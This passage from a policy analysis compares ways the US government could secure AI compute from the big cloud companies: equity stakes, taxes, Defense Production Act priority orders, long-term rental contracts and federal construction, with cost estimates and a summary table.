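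Foreign governments could make things worse. The European Union can investigate companies that receive subsidies from governments outside it, and Google would be an obvious candidate if the US Treasury backed it. Critics of Sanders' bill expect some of the business to move abroad, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). The Cairo Review suggests that open-source models, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive as Washington gains influence over the labs. It also points out that the Chinese government could take over its leading labs far more easily but has reason to hold back, because a takeover might drive away the engineers and customers the labs depend on.

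Supporters of public ownership answer that it is quite ordinary. Sanders, quoted in Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), points to more than 100 sovereign wealth funds around the world, "from Norway to Alaska". Cameron replies that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually finance such funds, because engineers, unlike oil fields, can move to Canada when ownership changes.

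Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, gives supporters a better argument, although he favors small stakes over a takeover. He thinks the largest AI firms have lost public trust and that a limited public share could win some of it back. If he is right, public ownership might keep customers who would otherwise turn against the companies.

Customers apparently care less about whether a government owns a company than about what they think that government would do with their data. The German state and its development bank own more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom, which controls T-Mobile US, and few American customers seem to mind. But several countries have kept Huawei out of their phone networks because they suspect it of ties to the Chinese government, which does not formally own it. A government that bought Google to control AI would have trouble reassuring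 customers.

### Buying a small stake

A 10% stake in each company would cost about $1.1 trillion. The money would go to the shareholders who sold, so none of it would fund construction. In return, the government would receive a tenth of the dividends, which total about $49 billion a year even counting Oracle's. Its share would be roughly $5 billion a year, or less than half a percent of the purchase price.

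If the government bought newly issued shares, the cash would go to the companies, as it went to Alphabet in its June share sale. They could then build more without borrowing, but their managers would still choose how to spend the money unless the government attached conditions to the purchase.

A shareholder with 10% can vote against directors but rarely choose them, and at Alphabet and Meta the founders would outvote it anyway. Kalash wants an independent fund to hold the government's shares, with its votes capped or suspended, because a government can't credibly act as a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once. The fund would deliberately have no say over data center spending.

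The government has a fairly solid legal basis for taking a stake in a company that agrees to it. The Congressional Research Service lists recent federal deals that include $8.9 billion of shares in Intel, $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies and $874 million in seven semiconductor companies. Together, these equal about 1% of the price of a 10% stake in the hyperscalers. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that a Senate panel wants limits on the Pentagon's stakes and a board to oversee them.

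The government has more bargaining power when a company is in trouble. In 2008 it took nearly 80% of AIG, a failing insurer, in exchange for a rescue loan. A judge later ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then dismissed the shareholders' claim, ruling that they had no right to bring it. The government might be able to get a stake in a collapsing AI lab this way, but it has nothing comparable to offer Microsoft, which can still pay for its own construction.

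### Taxing profits

Congress can tax the companies' profits without buying anything. At the third-quarter pace, the four earn about $550 billion a year in operating profit, excluding Meta's legal settlement. Raising the federal corporate tax rate from 21% to 31% would bring in at most $55 billion a year, about four weeks of their capex. Even a 100% tax on their profits would not collect the $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026.

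Even $55 billion is too high. Some of the profit is foreign, and since 2025 American tax law has again let companies deduct the full price of most new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. Harbor took in $40 million from its businesses in its second year and spent $55 million on building. If all $55 million went to equipment, Harbor would owe no profit tax for that year, whatever the rate.

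A higher tax rate would therefore do little to stop construction. At 31%, each $10 million that a profitable company spent on servers would cut its tax bill by $3.1 million. The Treasury would in effect cover 31% of the cost and later take 31% of what the servers earned. It would not collect much until the companies slowed their building.

Congress could raise more by making companies spread the deduction over several years, as they do in their published accounts. That would take cash from them while they were building data centers. Alphabet and Amazon, which already have negative free cash flow, would have to borrow more or order fewer machines. The Treasury would get the money, but it would not fund new data centers until Congress voted to spend it on them.

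### Ordering priority access

The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving a president quick access to compute, because its Title I puts federal orders ahead of a company's other work. The act can also shield the company from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays as a result.

Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) describes an Interior Department rule on energy supplies that requires companies to accept these orders, with some exceptions. Companies generally have 15 working days to reply to an ordinary order and 10 to reply to one with the highest rating. Some emergency orders allow only two days, and a willful violation is a crime. The Commerce Department runs a similar system for most industrial goods. Under its rules a supplier can refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular price and terms, so the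 government gets priority over other buyers but still pays the regular price.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a more aggressive use of the act. It also covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and read literally, it might let a president direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. To control a civilian market, a president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing serious disruption.

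Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100-megawatt data center in the United States that takes about 24 months to open and at first earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the government ordered all of its capacity for two years from January 2027, the government would pay up to $4.8 billion and could start using the chips almost immediately.

A second site would not open until January 2029 even if its owner started work on the day of the government's order. The order would not cover the cost of the land, the building or the chips. The owner would earn no more from the government than it did from its old customers, who would have to find machines elsewhere. By 2029 the chips in the first site would be two years older and the government would need newer ones. It could place another priority order, but under the Commerce Department's rules a company must reject an order it can't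 fill by the requested date and offer the earliest date it can meet.

The government could make matters worse by paying too little. If it changed its rules and paid half the regular price, the owner would lose up to $1.2 billion a year, more than twice the same model's $543 million estimate for the cost of opening a year late. Owners who expected this would have good reason to build their next site abroad.

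Priority orders may be more useful for construction when they cover electrical equipment instead of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that delays in getting a site running cost more than a doubling of its electricity price would. An order that moved a data center's transformers or turbines to the front of the line could let it open months sooner, but someone else would still have to pay for the data center.

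The act has some money of its own under Title III, which covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and commitments to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the act since fiscal 2020, most of it for the pandemic. The four hyperscalers plan to spend $2 billion a day in 2026, so they would spend that much in less than a week. The Defense Department has asked for another $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, which is about fifteen days of hyperscaler spending, but it plans to use the money for other things, such as missiles and critical minerals.

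These powers are also about to expire. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft of a stopgap spending law, moved their end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a five-year renewal that would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The bill text from the U.S. Congress would limit control over a civilian market to a year, plus an extension of up to 180 days, which is less time than it takes to build a data center.

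### Renting as a large customer

The government could get the hyperscalers to build capacity by signing long contracts for it before it exists, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It would need enough money and a believable promise to pay, but no power over the companies.

On the earlier assumption that each dollar of equipment brings in $1.50 of rent over six years, a contract worth $25 billion a year would support $100 billion of equipment. To support all $730 billion of the companies' 2026 spending, the government would pay about $180 billion a year. If it signed a similar contract every year, by the sixth year it would be paying about $1.1 trillion a year, 50% more than it would cost to buy each year's equipment outright.

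The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won in 2022, had an initial ceiling of $9 billion for all four. That is far less than Anthropic's minimum commitments to three of those companies, which come to $276 billion.

Federal law also makes it harder for the government to rent compute long-term. Agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, and most of their multi-year contracts can't run longer than five years, while Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs for ten. A hyperscaler building for a federal agency would have to account for the chance that a later Congress would stop paying.

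Congress could get around this by giving a state-owned lab the right to make its own long-term commitments. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, works roughly this way. It pays for its plants with customers' electricity bills and its own bonds, which Congress caps at $30 billion. A nationalized Anthropic with similar powers and a much higher cap could keep ordering data centers from Amazon without a yearly vote, though Amazon could still decline.

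### Paying for construction from the federal budget

Replacing the hyperscalers' spending would cost about $730 billion a year at the 2026 level. This is the simplest option legally because Congress can spend money on data centers without taking anyone's property. The government would own what it built. The sum equals about 10% of current federal spending and 68% of the Senate committee's defense bill. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, says the final defense figure will probably be closer to $1 trillion, which would raise the proportion to 73%.

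The cost would also grow. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, so matching them would require the equivalent of a second defense budget.

A program limited to AI would cost somewhat less, since the $730 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and some data centers abroad. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection that all companies together will make close to $600 billion of AI-related investments in the United States in 2026. The government would have to replace the full amount only if private building stopped completely, which is very unlikely if it takes over only the labs. If the hyperscalers cut their spending by a quarter, filling the gap would cost about $180 billion a year, or 17% of the defense bill.

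Congress would have trouble keeping to a construction schedule. It had not passed a full-year budget when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, so agencies have been running on a stopgap law that ends on 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the military can't start new production or speed up existing production under that law. A Pentagon data center program under the same rule could not have broken ground in October. The Senate Appropriations Committee notes that the armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 under a similar stopgap. Alphabet, by contrast, can raise its capex forecast mid-year, as it did in July.

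### The instruments side by side

The costs below use 2026 prices and plans. The government could set the four companies' data center budgets for 2027 only by buying all four. Appropriations would give it a separate budget.

| Instrument | What it reaches | Cost to the government | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying all four companies | Their cash, their compute and control of spending | About $11.2 trillion, plus any premium | The price, and customers who might leave |
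| Buying 10% of each | Dividends and a minority of votes | About $1.1 trillion | Founders can outvote it at Alphabet and Meta |
| Compulsory transfer of half the shares | Dividends and half the votes | No purchase price | A constitutional challenge |
| Raising the profit tax by ten points | Cash, up to $55 billion a year | No purchase price | Companies can deduct what they spend on servers |
| Priority orders | Compute that already exists | Regular prices, up to $2.4 billion a year for a 100-megawatt site | Creates no new capacity, and the law expires on 11 December |
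| Long rental contracts | New compute, if a company agrees to build it | About $25 billion a year for six years per $100 billion of equipment | Agencies can't easily promise money years ahead |
| Federal construction | New compute that the government owns | About $730 billion a year to replace all four companies' spending | Congress would have to fund it every year |
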